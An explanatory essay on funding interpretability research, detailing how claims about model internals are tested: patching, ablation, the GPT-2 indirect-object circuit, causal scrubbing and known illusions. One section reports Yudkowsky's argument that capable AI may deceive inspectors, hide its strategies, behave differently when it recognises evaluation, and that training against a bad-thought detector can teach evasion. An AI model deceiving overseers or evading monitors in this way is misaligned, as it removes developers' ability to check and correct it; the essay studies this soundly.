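# Why interpretability progress is easier to verify than other alignment work, and what that means for funding

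## The argument and the terms it depends on

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computation, and many of its researchers hope it will help with alignment. Foundations, companies, governments and private donors fund both, but they often cannot tell whether the work they paid for was any good. This is an old problem in research funding, and it is unusually bad here. Funders of a drug trial can see whether patients got better, but when researchers argue that a training method will keep a far more capable system honest, funders have only the argument to judge, because that system may not exist for years.

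Funders and researchers disagree even about what is in short supply. Wentworth (2023), in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, reported, mostly from word of mouth, that grantmakers had for some years had money left over after funding everything they found promising, and that this had reversed within a month or two. A later post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says the shortage is of people to investigate grants. One reply disputed that a lack of investigators must leave money unspent. The writer named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million, and described a fund that hires people for a month or two to distribute millions based on the common-sense view that a group seems good and short of money. This leaves open how anyone would find out later whether the common-sense view was right.

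In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that interpretability is one area where a funder can avoid this problem. Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone by default. His argument is easier to follow with some knowledge of what researchers can look at inside a model.

### Inside a neural network

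The models behind chatbots are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule turns negative sums into 0 and leaves other sums unchanged. If a unit with weights of 3 and −4 receives 2 and 1, the sum is 6 − 4 = 2, so it outputs 2. If it receives 1 and 1, the sum is −1, so it outputs 0. These outputs are called activations, and the network computes them afresh for every input. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the network's outputs, and they are fixed afterwards. A large model has billions of weights, and no programmer chose any of them by hand.

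Anyone who holds a model's weights can print out every activation for any input, but this has taught people less about AIs than one might expect. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that neuroscientists, who cannot read out every neuron's firing every second, still know more about the brains of AI researchers than AI researchers know about their AIs.

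So researchers look for larger units of explanation than the single number. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to represent one concept or property, such as "this text is in French". They look for patterns because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One common instrument is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of a large dictionary. If *x* is the list of activations at some point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

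*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is a fixed pattern (one entry in the dictionary), each *f* is a number for how strongly that pattern is present, and nearly all the *f*s are zero for any one input. A circuit is a set of connected model components that, on the researchers' account, carries out one identifiable computation. People who look for specific parts and steps of this sort call their work "mechanistic" interpretability.

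An example shows how such accounts can be tested. By late 2024, people had noticed that models of the time would answer yes when asked whether 9.9 is less than 9.11. (Yudkowsky and Soares mention the error in *If Anyone Builds It* when introducing a demonstration by the research lab Transluce, which they count among the more amazing feats of interpretability they had seen.) Suppose a researcher suspects that the model is treating the numbers as software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9, and finds a group of activations that rises whenever version numbers appear. She can set that group to zero, ask again and see whether the answer changes.

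An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation or component, made to measure its effect on the output. Removing the component, as she did here, is called ablation. She could also copy in the group's values from a run on a different question, perhaps one about prices, which is called patching. If the answer flips, but does not flip when she zeroes other groups of the same size, her suspicion has passed a test it could have failed. That is some evidence of its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model actually performs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can repeat the experiment on the same model and input with exactly one thing changed, which is possible in few sciences.

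### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky had a low opinion of alignment spending before he made the proposal. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (Yudkowsky and others, 2021) records a chat in which someone asked him how he felt about the growth of the safety community. He said he felt very grim about it. He argued that people like projects they know will succeed and lead to a publishable paper, which rules out real research at the start, and that spending more money on the problem "just produces more low-quality work". He made a partial exception for Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. He thought Olah would get far too little done far too late, but was at least on a path to something important.

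A year later Yudkowsky put the complaint more exactly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. He wrote that AI safety has no "recognition function" that would pick out real progress if it happened, so a billion dollars would buy mostly noise and drown out what little progress people were making elsewhere. He thought funders could not tell good work from bad unless he supervised them, and he did not have the stamina for that. He had slightly more hope for promising large payments for good work after it was done, and keeping those payments separate from advances to people who might do some.

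The proposal of March 2023 applies the same complaint and finds an exception to it. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, episode 368 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview of more than three hours, he called for prizes on the scale of a billion dollars to draw bright young physicists into interpretability. His reason was that in this field one can tell whether somebody has made a discovery. He kept the claim small. It held for this one narrow case, and he thought other alignment spending much harder to aim. (He has also opened a public prediction market on what interpretability will find.)

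This can be reconciled with *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky had written that nobody can give $5 million apiece to acknowledged geniuses from other fields and expect great alignment work in return. One of his reasons was that such people earned their reputations in fields where feedback is quick and clear, and might do worse without it. A physicist who moves to interpretability keeps that feedback. A prize also pays for a result that somebody has already checked, so the funder does not have to guess beforehand who will produce one. Yudkowsky may not have had this reconciliation in mind.

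### The argument in steps

He was talking in an interview, and anyone who wants to examine the argument has to assemble it from what he said there and what he had written before. It comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers can test narrow claims about a network on that same network.
2. Researchers cannot test many other alignment claims before those claims matter.
3. Money that funders spend without a way to tell good work from bad tends to buy bad work.
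4. So marginal money, the next dollar a funder has to place, should favour the testable area.

Replication bears most directly on premise 1. Two teams given the same network and the same claim about it should reach the same verdict, and an explanation that holds on one set of inputs should hold on a fresh set of the same kind. Experimenters can get sharper evidence by planting a behaviour or mechanism in a model, so that they know what a correct investigation should find, and then checking whether the usual tests favour the right explanation. If wrong explanations often pass, premise 1 is doubtful and the tests are of no use to a funder, however easy they were to run.

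For premise 2, Yudkowsky relied on an asymmetry between beliefs and goals. When a system has a false belief, its predictions come out wrong and training corrects it. But training doesn't correct a goal that matches what the developers want in every case they tried and departs from it in cases they did not try, because nothing has gone wrong yet. In MIRI's list, he added that a system aware of its own situation can choose its outputs to deceive the people inspecting them, so inspecting behaviour cannot settle the facts it might want to hide. In a milder version of this worry, a model that isn't plotting anything may still recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and this can change how it behaves.

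Not everybody in the 2021 discussion accepted this. One anonymous participant thought it very unlikely that a system would appear to follow human wishes and then switch at some level of power, and expected earlier signs that attentive designers would catch. Yudkowsky replied that training bad strategies out of a weak system would not keep them out of a strong one, and that hiding what it is doing is a useful strategy for a very capable system. They disagree about how well the behavior of weak systems predicts how strong ones will behave. Researchers could build a track record on this question by using tests on one generation of models to predict the behavior of the next, then scoring the predictions when it arrives. Good scores would count against premise 2. They would not quite refute Yudkowsky, because he fears the first system that could actually defeat its makers, and no earlier system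 is an example of that.

The argument also depends on which claims the word "many" covers. Plenty of research outside interpretability, such as experiments on how trained agents behave today, produces results within days. If most fundable alignment work is like that, interpretability is much less distinctive.

Premise 3 has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that a funder who cannot judge the work gets a poor return. The strong reading, found in Yudkowsky's remark about noise, is that bad work also does damage by burying the good. Machine learning is an awkward case for him, because it is huge and takes in a great deal of money, yet keeps advancing. His defender would answer that machine learning has the way to recognize good work that he finds missing in alignment, since it has benchmarks anyone can run and leading conferences that reject most submissions. That seems a fair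 answer, but it makes the premise depend on how bad alignment is at recognizing good work, which could be measured. People who do not know which proposals won funding could score the results some years later. More cheaply, experienced evaluators could rank the same proposals independently. If their rankings were uncorrelated, it would be hard to argue that their judgement added much.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if interpretability findings are worth knowing and more funding would produce more of them.

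Yudkowsky himself has given reasons to doubt that the discoveries would be worth enough. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that learning that a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a high-strength system that isn't. If developers train a model against a detector of bad thoughts, they are partly training it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. A participant in the 2021 chat was more optimistic, arguing that people can solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky did not deny this, but suspected that they disagreed about how much time was left and how hard alignment is, rather than about what small solutions can add up to in a few decades. A funder who expects to have decades can therefore accept more of the argument's conclusion than Yudkowsky's forecasts seem to allow. The relevant evidence would be cases in which a finding about a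 model's internals changed what a developer did.

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute part of neuroscience's lead over interpretability to its greater age and far greater funding, which counts in favour of funding interpretability. They also take the lead as a sign that interpretability is hard, which counts against funding it, or at least suggests that a funder should not expect much per dollar. To judge whether money produces discoveries, a funder would need a record of whether verified findings increased as budgets and staff grew.

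### Local, tool and safety claims

The argument depends on what "narrow claims" means. Interpretability researchers make claims that vary greatly in scope, sometimes in a single paper, so separate names for them are useful.

A local claim is a statement about one mechanism in one model on a stated range of inputs. For example, the researcher with the version numbers claims that a particular group of activations in one model pushes the answer towards the wrong number on questions that compare two decimals. Because the claim specifies the model, the activations and the questions, a sceptic knows exactly which experiment to run.

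A tool claim is a statement that a method reliably finds or fixes something useful across models, and does so better than simpler methods. Suppose she says that her way of finding such groups will locate the causes of arithmetic errors in language models generally, and will do so better than reading the models' written working. One flipped answer is almost no evidence for that. She would need to test her method on many models, preferably including some with planted answers, and compare it with a baseline, a simpler method run on the same task. Researchers can do this, but it costs more and they do it less often. Martian, a company that offers grants and prizes for interpretability work, complains that the field has no shared benchmarks and that many researchers compare their results only with other interpretability methods, or on examples they picked by hand.

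A safety claim is a statement that a system will behave acceptably in use, or that some work has lowered the risk from AI. One example is "Models that pass this inspection will not mislead their users." Many of the conclusions people ultimately hope to draw from interpretability are also safety claims. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that better interpretability could greatly improve our ability to set bounds on the range of errors a model might make. Such a bound has to cover untested inputs, and no number of successful interventions on known inputs can establish it without further argument.

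The difference between the first kind of claim and the last came up in the 2021 chat, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested that developers should deploy only systems with proven constraints on their behaviour. Yudkowsky did not think this would help with systems like today's, even though a proof is a stricter check than any experiment. He said that one can prove error bounds on a network's multiplications, but the theorem will have no bearing on whether the AI kills anyone, because arithmetic error was never the danger. He called this a gap in type between what people can prove and what they want to ensure. An interpretability result can pass every test its authors set and still leave the same gap.

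Premise 1 is most plausible for local claims, so Yudkowsky's argument is strongest there. For a tool claim, the premise's plausibility depends on whether somebody has funded the larger comparison. A safety claim about a future system falls under premise 2 even if an interpretability researcher makes it, and funders usually come to the field hoping it will produce such a claim.

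## How to check a claim about a model's internals

Someone who has a model's weights can save every activation from a run, overwrite one of them, and let the network recompute everything that depends on it. Apart from small rounding differences, the run comes out the same every time, so if the output changes, the overwritten activation caused it. A neuroscientist cannot repeat an experiment this exactly, because the volunteer remembers the question, and an economist cannot rerun an economy with a different interest rate.

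A researcher can still waste this control by asking a vague question or deciding afterwards what counts as an answer. A careful researcher follows a fixed order. She first states the claim so that it predicts a measurable effect, then fixes the inputs and the pass mark. Next she intervenes on the model and runs control experiments. Finally, she tests the claim on held-out inputs, which she did not use to develop it, and has someone else repeat the work.

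### Before the experiment

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory, gives a deliberately simple example of a testable claim. Suppose one unit in a network represents a person standing in front of a camera. Then switching the unit on should lead to faces in the footage the model predicts, and the unit should tend to fire when a person is likely to be there. An experimenter can measure both. ARC doesn't expect real models to contain such a convenient unit, and it considers finding the unit the hard part. But ARC argues that finding explanations would become a well-posed search problem if researchers had a formal definition of an explanation and a program to verify explanations.

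Many claims are looser than this. For example, "These activations are involved in comparing numbers" is compatible with almost any result. The researcher with the version numbers could instead predict that copying her group of activations from "Is 9.9 less than 9.11?" into the same question about prices will make the model answer that wrong too, and that copying other groups of the same size will not.

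She should then write down which questions she will use and how large an effect counts as success, because the pass mark can decide the conclusion. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinarily trained model with an adversarially trained one, and counts how many connections a circuit needs to reproduce a given share of each model's performance on one language task. At a pass mark of 70% the ordinary model has the smaller circuit, with 512 connections against 1,000. At 90% it needs 4,000 against 1,000, and at 95% it needs 16,000 against 2,000. Anyone who picked the mark after seeing these figures could report either model as the simpler one. (The paper reports every level, and does not count anything below 85% as a circuit.)

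### Intervening and scoring

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and the researcher has to choose what to replace it with. Setting the activations to zero is easiest, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual output, so zeroing it can break the model for reasons unrelated to the claim. The researcher can instead use the component's average over some set of inputs, or its value on another input drawn at random, which is called resampling. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that averaging and resampling delete only what varies across the chosen inputs. If every input has the same grammar but different names, both methods remove information about the names and leave information about the grammar in place.

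Patching needs a pair of inputs. Researchers call them clean and corrupted: the clean one shows the behaviour under study, and the corrupted one resembles it but lacks the detail that matters. Here the clean input is the bare question about 9.9 and 9.11, which the model gets wrong, and the corrupted input is the price question, which it gets right, so the names are a little unfortunate. For a score, she can take the model's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no". (Logits are the raw numbers a model computes for each possible next word before it turns them into probabilities.) Suppose the score is 4.0 on the clean question and −1.0 on the corrupted one. She runs the corrupted question again, copies in her group's activations from the clean run, and gets 3.0. Then

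recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3.0 − (−1.0)) / (4.0 − (−1.0)) = 4.0 / 5.0 = 0.8

Copying that one group carried over 80% of the difference between the two questions, and the model now gets the price question wrong. A recovery of 0 would mean the patch had no effect.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes flaws in the formula. A patch can overshoot, giving a value above 1, or push the score the wrong way, giving a value below 0. If the clean and corrupted scores are close together, the division exaggerates small effects. With a clean score of −0.9 and a corrupted score of −1.0, a patch that raises the score by only half a point has a "recovery" of 5.

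She could also do the reverse, starting from the clean question and copying in corrupted values. The wrong answer should go away if she corrupts her group, and survive if she corrupts everything else. The second test is stricter than the one that gave 0.8. As Miller and colleagues explain, when clean values enter a corrupted run, the signal can still travel onwards through parts of the network outside the proposed circuit, whereas corrupting everything else forces it through the circuit.

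### Controls, fresh inputs and other people

A recovery of 0.8 means little until she knows what other groups of components would have scored. Barez and colleagues recommend running the same test on random sets of components of the same size, and measuring the effect on behaviours the claim does not mention. If ablating her group also ruins the model's spelling, she has probably found something the model needs more generally. She then tests the claim on new numbers and new wordings, without adjusting it to fit them.

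The last step is for somebody else to repeat the work, which takes little effort if the first team has published it in a usable form. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that laboratories state every claim in the same terms (components, connections, interventions and measured outcomes) and release files from which a program can recompute the scores. AI agents could do much of this work, but an agent that appears to rediscover a famous result may just be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the best-known circuit in the field, including the roles of its parts, but credits the work to the wrong company.

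### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, described this circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Few papers make it so easy to follow one claim through the whole procedure, though the work is now old and GPT-2 small was tiny even by 2022 standards.

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small does this by finding the names, ruling out the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the score averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3%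 of the time.

The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. An attention head moves information from one word position to another, and researchers say it "attends" to the words it draws from.

| Type of head | Number | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Pass information about each word to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect that a name has already occurred |
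| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers away from the repeated name (S is for "subject") |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push against the right name |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a refined form of patching. Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component, so it cannot show whether one head affects another directly. In path patching, the researchers first save all activations on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then rerun the original with the sending head set to its value from the altered sentence and every other head frozen at its original value, and record the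 receiving head's new input. Finally, they run the original again, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded one, and measure how far the score falls.

They then tested many of the roles separately. If the name movers copy whatever name they attend to, then giving them an arbitrary name should put that name among the model's top five candidates for the next word. This happened more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues made a bolder prediction about the S-inhibition heads, which they proposed carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. When they patched in outputs with both signals reversed, the score went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one. A mistaken account of those heads would probably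 not have predicted that.

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup heads. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over their function. They included eight of these in the circuit, using a 2% cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. The discovery made them suspicious of their own account, so they ran three further tests on the circuit.

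The researchers use "faithfulness" to mean whether the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model. This is narrower than the faithfulness of an explanation in general, since a circuit could match the model's output and still work differently. To test this, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had three unrelated names. The circuit scored 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. This percentage is one score divided by the other, without subtracting a corrupted score. The same method gives 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75 rather than 0.8 on the invented numbers above, so anyone comparing percentages across papers has to check which formula each one uses. The test also left the network's other main components, its MLP layers, switched on. When the researchers knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the model could not do the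 task at all.

Their completeness test checks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. If a model has two identical circuits, either of which can do the job, a researcher who finds only one will still get a perfect faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. They could not try every set, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The gaps were small when they removed random sets or whole types of head. But when a program built sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original score. (The match with the earlier percentage is a coincidence.) This showed that the circuit was incomplete, but the researchers could not say what was missing because these sets mixed several types of head.

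The minimality test checks whether the circuit includes heads that play no part in the task. A head passes if removing it makes a difference in at least one situation where some other heads have already been removed. Every head passed, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original score.

They also compared their circuit with a naive version that had no backup or negative heads and fewer of some other types. The naive circuit was just as faithful. It differed from the full model by 0.1, nominally better than the full circuit's 0.46. It did worse than the full circuit when random sets of heads or whole types of head were removed, and about equally badly against the program that searched for gaps. Faithfulness alone would have given no reason to prefer the full circuit.

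The researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake on new inputs. If the model works by spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it choose the wrong one more often. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model chose the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. As a control, they inserted a sentence about John instead, and errors fell to 0.4%, so the increase wasn't caused simply by adding a sentence. They acknowledged that somebody could have found these examples without the circuit.

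The paper's pass marks are its weakest part by the standards of the procedure. Wang and colleagues wrote that some gaps "should be small" and others high, but gave no numbers, so readers must judge whether 87% is good. To their credit, they reported near the start that the circuit fails the most challenging tests.

Miller and colleagues later returned to the same task and noticed that Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. They compared seven earlier studies, found that no two had used the same method, and showed that seemingly minor changes in method often change the faithfulness score substantially. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, fixed an analysis plan in advance, then ran automated circuit-finding tools on GPT-2 small for the same task under 15,840 combinations of settings, each taken from a published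 implementation. Fewer than half the combinations yielded a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, and 73.2% of pairs of statements disagreed. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late ones. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

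Some of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. Among circuits of the same size, the statements disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the tools do find something. Also, Mahale was testing automated searches, whereas people identified the 26 heads and tested many of them one at a time. Still, a funder who reads that "the circuit" for some behaviour sits in the late layers should ask how many other reasonable settings the researchers tried.

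### Testing a whole hypothesis at once

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality all test which parts belong in a circuit, but give little evidence of whether each part computes what the researchers think it does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, describes a stricter test that covers both the choice of parts and what each one computes.

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a small network reads three numbers, and a researcher believes that part A checks whether the first is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. She believes that part C and the third number are irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if she is right about A, its activation from the second input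 should work equally well in a run on the first. If she is right about C, its activation could come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps throughout the network, working back from the output to the input and choosing replacements at random from all those the hypothesis allows. It then measures how much of the original performance is left. A more specific hypothesis usually permits more swaps, so it is more likely to fail.

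Redwood Research used this test to check three claims about a small model that judges whether brackets are balanced. When the test imposed two of the claims, the model kept 88% or 84% of its performance, depending on which two. With all three, it kept 72%, and Redwood concluded that the claims were reasonably but not completely accurate. Redwood also tested a simple account of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. This account recovered only 35%. The score rose to 86% after they revised the account to let the relevant heads compare three consecutive words instead of one and added some further routes for information. The low first score suggests that the test can detect when a plausible explanation is inadequate. But revising a hypothesis until its score rises partly fits it to the data, and researchers need to test it on new text to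 find out how much.

The method has a loophole at the other end. Someone who claims only that the whole network matters permits no swaps, and passes. Nor can it tell apart two properties that always occur together in the data, so a detector for one may pass as a detector for the other. Redwood Research acknowledges that false or incomplete hypotheses can get through, and suggests letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis in whatever way changes its score the most. (For readers who want the common theory, Geiger (2025) treats patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis as cases of what he calls causal abstraction.)

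### What papers in 2026 ask for

Several papers in 2026 argue that the field should hold itself to stricter rules. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked at ten interpretability papers and found that none included what they count as a falsifiability test, though three did part of the job. They chose the ten by hand, so the count says little about the field as a whole. They want authors to do what economists do when they claim that one thing causes another: state the assumptions that the claim needs, put at least one under strain, and say what changes if it fails. One such assumption is that patching does not wake up parallel circuits that are normally dormant. The backup heads in GPT-2 are a case where ablation did just that. Lin and Liu give Wang and colleagues no credit for falsifiability, which seems harsh, because the program that hunted for gaps was an attempt to break their own circuit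 and it succeeded. (They also describe the paper as patching 10 heads, when the circuit has 26.)

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asks researchers to name in advance an observation that would invalidate each kind of evidence. In the test case, a model answers a multiple-choice question after reading that an expert picked a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue made the wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. But when asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The cue clearly affects the answer, but it is still unknown whether it also affects the computation that produces the explanation.

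In the most promising result, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that predicted which option the expert had named, with an *R*² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). Intervening along that direction changed the explanation's computation more than intervening along a random direction with similar geometry. Many papers would have stopped at that comparison. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels, which contain no real information about the cue, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, and this undermines the claim. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly concludes that researchers should not credit an attention head with a role until it passes a matched intervention, even if the head matters to the behaviour and carries readable information.

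Eftekharizadeh also split the questions into one set for building each method, one for settling the remaining choices and one for the final test, and analysed the final set only once. A failed control means only that the model's use of the cue is "not established" for the route tested, because the model might use the cue in some other way. One further model passed on a single measure, but the intervention and its control had changed the activations by unequal amounts, so the paper reports that difference as a possible explanation for the pass.

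For pass marks set in advance, the most explicit example is McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a study of a two-layer model with about 104,000 weights that reads sequences of brackets. McCann set four numerical marks before the analysis:

- The account's outputs had to be almost identical to the model's.
- Its weights had to match the model's once harmless relabelling was undone.
- Its predictions of what patching each component would do had to correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99.
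- Its predictions of what ablating each component would do had to meet the same mark.

On the original model, the account passed three of the four tests, but McCann acknowledges that those passes were worthless as evidence. The account came from the model's own weights, so the weights matched automatically, and the method for predicting effects was mathematically equivalent to measuring them. Only the test of outputs could fail, and the account failed it with 1.74 times the permitted error. The other three became real tests when McCann applied the account to copies of the model trained from different random starting points. The account failed those too, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. McCann attributes this to the copies computing the same thing in rotated internal coordinates. A funder can therefore ask whether a result could have missed the pass mark, and how.

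Barez and colleagues want separate scores, because a method that does well on one may do badly on another. They propose five:

- Attribution faithfulness is how well the importance a method assigns to each component agrees with the measured effect of intervening on it.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- Stability is whether the findings survive new random seeds, different settings and paraphrased inputs.
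- Causal validity is whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- Human interpretability is whether people understand and predict the model better with the explanation than without it.

The vocabulary is a trap here, since their completeness is close to what Wang and colleagues call faithfulness.

The GPT-2 circuit shows why one score is not enough. Under causal validity, sufficiency is the share of the original score that remains when only the chosen components are active, which is 0.87 for the 26 heads. Necessity is the share lost when the chosen components are removed. It is only 0.05 for the three name movers, even though they contribute the most in a normal run, because backup heads compensate for their removal. A stability score would reveal the disagreement between Mahale's circuits, which a paper that reported only the other scores could miss.

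Barez and colleagues admit that their thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and that running every test may cost too much for large studies. So a funder can reasonably insist that researchers choose a pass mark beforehand, but not that 90% is the right one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders, on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none yet meets all three.

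### What a pass establishes

Suppose the version-number researcher's recovery is 0.8 against a pass mark of 0.7 that she wrote down beforehand, random groups score near zero, the effect holds on new numbers, and a second team gets the same result. She has then shown only that, in this model and on questions of this kind, this group of activations has roughly this effect on the answer. Even that is provisional, because an account can pass such tests and still be wrong about the mechanism. This is one reason to try methods on models with planted answers.

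The GPT-2 circuit shows how local a claim about a model's internals can be. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. Even in GPT-2 small, the model's behavior went beyond their analysis on the sentences that repeated both names. The S-inhibition heads began attending to the second "Mary" as well, and the researchers did not fully understand what happened next. They compared their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where findings about one species are often useful for others. Findings about circuits may well be useful for other models too, but researchers have to check each new model to find out.

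## How an internal explanation can pass its test and still be wrong

Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly added a control to an explanation that had passed the field's usual test and found that it failed. The early cases are simple, because the usual test then was to look at the explanation and see whether it made sense.

### Explanations that looked right

A saliency map marks which parts of an image mattered to a model's classification. If a model labels a photo as a bird and the map highlights the bird's outline, most people will believe the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked what the maps would look like for a model that had learned nothing. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map at each step. A map that reflects what the classifier has learned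 should change as the weights are randomized.

Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change on any model or dataset. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the test, and so did ordinary GradCAM. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but someone judging by eye could easily have missed that the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the model's answer, lost their relation to the original map almost immediately.

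For a second control, Adebayo and colleagues trained models on images with shuffled labels. Such a model can memorise its training set but does no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the model's answer. They argue that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it was not explaining the diagnoses. They also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and its output looked strikingly like the maps that had failed. This probably explains why people found those maps convincing, since they expect the evidence to be at an object's edges.

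*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the control's results depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, where the experimenters knew which object determined the label. The 2018 result may therefore have made that method look worse than it is, but it still shows that a plausible picture is poor evidence.

Researchers who study language models often label a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tried this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described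 a historical event. In novels, it responded most to sentences in which characters took things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have given the neuron a clear but wrong label.

The team then had two annotators look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that activated a neuron most strongly or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), but for only 4 of 29 random sets (14%). That comparison alone would have looked like a success. However, the annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions in BERT's activations (82%), about as often as for individual neurons. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the most extreme sentences along almost any direction will resemble each other. Across the datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct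 patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence that some directions keep a meaning from one dataset to another, but ten sentences from one dataset are not enough to identify them.

### Interventions that mislead

Unlike those two tests, patching changes something inside the model, but it can also mislead, especially when a researcher patches only one direction in a component's activations.

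Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A network reads a number *x*, computes the three activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*

The third activation passes the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patches from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). She patches along a direction that mixes the first two activations equally. The runs differ by 4 in the first activation and don't differ in the second, so the patch splits the difference evenly and adds 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

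This is exactly what the network would output if it had read 5, but she produced it by switching on a dormant pathway, one that the network never uses. The matching output makes it seem that she has found where the network stores its input.

The same thing happens in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Makelov and colleagues used a program to search one MLP layer for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. Patching along the direction it found cut the model's score (the right name's logit minus the wrong one's) by 46.7%, which seemed to show that the direction encoded name order. But patching the entire layer raised the score by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect anything downstream, patching cut the score by only 13.5%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that layer's activations are disconnected in this way, so a search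 can draw on many of them to build such illusions.

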